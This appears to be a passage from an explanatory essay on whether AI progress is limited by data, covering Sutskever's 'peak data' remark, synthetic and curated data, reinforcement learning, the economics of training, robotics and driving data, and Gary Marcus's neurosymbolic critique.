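Sutskever gave the best-known warning about the supply of text at the NeurIPS conference in Vancouver in December 2024. "Pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end," he said, because computing power was growing and data was not: "we have but one internet" (Dastin, 2024, *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says*, Reuters). Nieman Lab (2024) also quotes him as saying, "We've achieved peak data and there'll be no more". According to The Decoder, he compared training data to fossil fuels, which are also finite.

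In the same talk, he said that superintelligent machines "obviously" lay ahead, so he was not predicting a limit for neural networks. He suggested that progress could continue if models generated new data, for instance, or compared several answers before choosing one.

People still write, so "no more" is an exaggeration, but the supply of human text grows even more slowly than the web does. Stanford HAI cites an analysis by the company Graphite, which found that machines had produced just over half of the content newly published online since January 2025.

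If developers reached a limit on web text around the time of the talk, the limit did not slow the rise in scores. The best result on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by 16.5 points in the 21 months before December 2024 and by 24.7 points in the 21 months after. Sutskever gave no date for the end of pretraining, and companies still pretrain on web text, so that part of his prediction has neither failed nor come true.

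A year later he made a broader criticism. According to CTech's summary of his interview with Patel, he said that the industry's reliance on scaling had "hit a wall" and that models that do brilliantly on tests remain fragile in real use. Higher test scores can't refute the second point, because it is about how models perform outside tests.

### Other sources of data

Developers overcame successive data shortages by changing what they trained on. Labels were the scarce resource in 2017, but pretraining on unlabelled text removed most of the need for them. Images, video and sound could supplement text. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimates that, with these included, between 400 trillion and 20 quadrillion tokens will be available by 2030. The upper figure is fifty times the lower, largely because nobody knows how much of this material would be useful.

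Text written by other models has helped less than many people hoped. In 2026, Stanford HAI found no definitive evidence that it can fully replace human text in pretraining. A model can deteriorate badly if generated text replaces human text, but keeping some human text in the training data prevents this. Mixing the two can make training five to ten times faster, but the finished model is no better than one trained on human text alone. Generated data works better after pretraining, when developers train a model for particular skills.

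Selecting better text also helps. Stanford HAI's example is OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI with about a ninetieth as many weights as xAI's Grok 4. Its developers removed duplicates and low-quality text, and the report describes its results on several tests as comparable to Grok 4's. That may overstate the similarity, since the report's chart for one mathematics competition shows OLMo 3 scoring 78.1 per cent and Grok 4 92.7.

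Reinforcement learning probably did more than any of these for mathematics and programming. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that human text might run out by 2030 but that data in general would not, because reinforcement learning turns computation into new training data. Villalobos and colleagues had noted in 2024 that generated data reliably helped only in narrow fields such as mathematics and programming. A program can check a proof or run code, but no program can reliably assess whether a eulogy is moving or a business plan is sound. For work of that kind, companies still depend on human judgement, which is slow and expensive to collect.

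No one outside the companies can say how much each of these methods contributed, because the companies don't publish the details of their training.

### When inefficiency pays

A simple formula shows why a company can make money from a learner that needs far more data than a person does, as Patel argues in his essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. If *F* is the cost of teaching a model a skill, *n* is the number of times customers use the skill and *c* is the cost of running the model once, then

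average cost per use = *F*/*n* + *c*

Suppose it costs $50 million to train a model to fill in a certain tax form. Training adds 5 cents to the cost of each form if the model fills in a billion of them, but $5,000 if it fills in only 10,000, in which case an accountant would be cheaper. The accountant may have learned the form in an afternoon, but can fill in only one at a time.

By this argument, the need for data limits which tasks a model can profitably learn, not how well it can do common ones. Companies will train models for tasks that millions of customers share, but a task that comes up twice a year in one factory will not repay the cost unless the model can learn it from the prompt. Patel thinks the companies are betting that most office work is common in this sense, and he doubts that it always is. Even software engineers, whose jobs many people expect to be automated first, face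 problems every day that differ a good deal from anything in the training data.

So far, the bet seems to have paid off, at least in sales. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that the leading companies' revenues had been tripling each year. But revenue doesn't show whether the companies recover what they spend, and investors could still decide that the next improvement costs too much. Progress would then slow for lack of money, even if plenty of data remained.

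### Robots and cars

The methods that relieved the shortage of text work much less well for machines that act in the physical world. The web contains trillions of words but hardly any records of the forces and movements needed to load a dishwasher. Reinforcement learning is also slow on physical robots. A thousand attempts at a one-minute task take a robot almost 17 hours, and someone has to put the dishes back after each attempt.

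Patel points out that a person can learn within hours to operate almost any robot arm or humanoid robot by remote control. Companies have recorded millions of hours of demonstrations, but robots trained on them still can't do complex, open-ended tasks. This contrast suggests that the robots' hardware is not the main obstacle.

BestHub reports that household robots succeed at 12 per cent of tasks in real settings, compared with 89.4 per cent in a simulated test called RLBench. The tasks probably differ, so the figures don't measure exactly how much performance drops between simulation and reality. Still, the gap suggests that practice in a simulator, although unlimited, is a poor substitute for experience in real homes.

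Driving is a less extreme case because cars can record data all day, but examples of rare events are still hard to collect. If a situation comes up once in a million miles, collecting a thousand examples takes about a billion miles of driving. Marcus's 2022 essay describes a Tesla that failed to recognise a person holding a stop sign in the middle of the road, so the human driver had to take over. A learner driver would have understood the scene without having practised it.

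Marcus warned in the same essay that the industry had largely relied on scaling and might lose tens of billions of dollars if scaling did not lead to safe self-driving cars. Waymo has since carried paying passengers in driverless cars in several American cities, so the need for data did not make self-driving cars impossible. By Patel's estimate, though, its cars needed far more data than a learner driver does. The forecast of a limit has held up best in robotics, where data remain scarce and each new home or workshop may require more.

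### Marcus's reply

Marcus does not accept that events proved him wrong. In a 2025 interview with Communications of the ACM, he said that his 2022 essay was about why scaling would not lead to artificial general intelligence. That is fair to the essay's argument that deep learning was only one of several things trustworthy AI would need, but it leaves out the suggestion that diminishing returns might already have begun.

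He can also point to reliability, which was the essay's main concern. Even Epoch AI, which expects rapid progress until 2030, wrote in 2025 that models "frequently veer into illogical hallucinations" and fail to apply steps of reasoning that would seem natural to a person, though it added that reliability had improved gradually as models grew. Saying that models are unreliable is a weaker criticism than saying that progress has hit a wall, but it is important to anyone who wants to use a model in a hospital or a car.

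His other reply concerns how the newer systems work. He has long advocated hybrid systems, usually called *neurosymbolic*, that combine neural networks with classical AI. In the interview he recommended this again, comparing neural networks to fast, automatic thinking and classical AI to deliberate reasoning, but he did not think the combination would be enough on its own. According to You On AI's *Gary Marcus*, he has said that some celebrated recent systems "accidentally vindicated neurosymbolic AI" by adding reasoning steps and tools to a neural network.

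When a model writes and runs a program, a system that applies explicit rules to variables does part of the work. The programs that check a model's proofs and code during reinforcement learning are also symbolic, so symbolic systems helped with the shortage of data as well as with reasoning. The models that improved quickly after 2024 were therefore not simply larger versions of GPT-3, and their success doesn't show that predicting more web text would have been enough.

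But the hybrid that Marcus described in 2018 used networks for perception and symbolic programs for inference. In current systems, the network itself does much of the inference. It learned through training when to use a tool, how to write the program and how to interpret the result. The network also produces its chains of reasoning as text, one token at a time. GPT-6 Astra achieved its official scores on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 without being able to run code, so tools don't account for everything the newer models can do.

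Whether Marcus's broader prediction held depends on what counts as another technique. If a calculator or a proof checker is enough, he was right, but hardly anyone had denied that a network could benefit from one. He may have meant built-in variables and rules inside the system that does the reasoning, but the leading models improved for years without any publicly known component of that kind. He set no deadline and no test for general intelligence, so a better model can't refute his claim that deep learning alone will not reach it. Only a system that everyone accepted as generally intelligent could, and people would still argue about whether it used deep learning alone.
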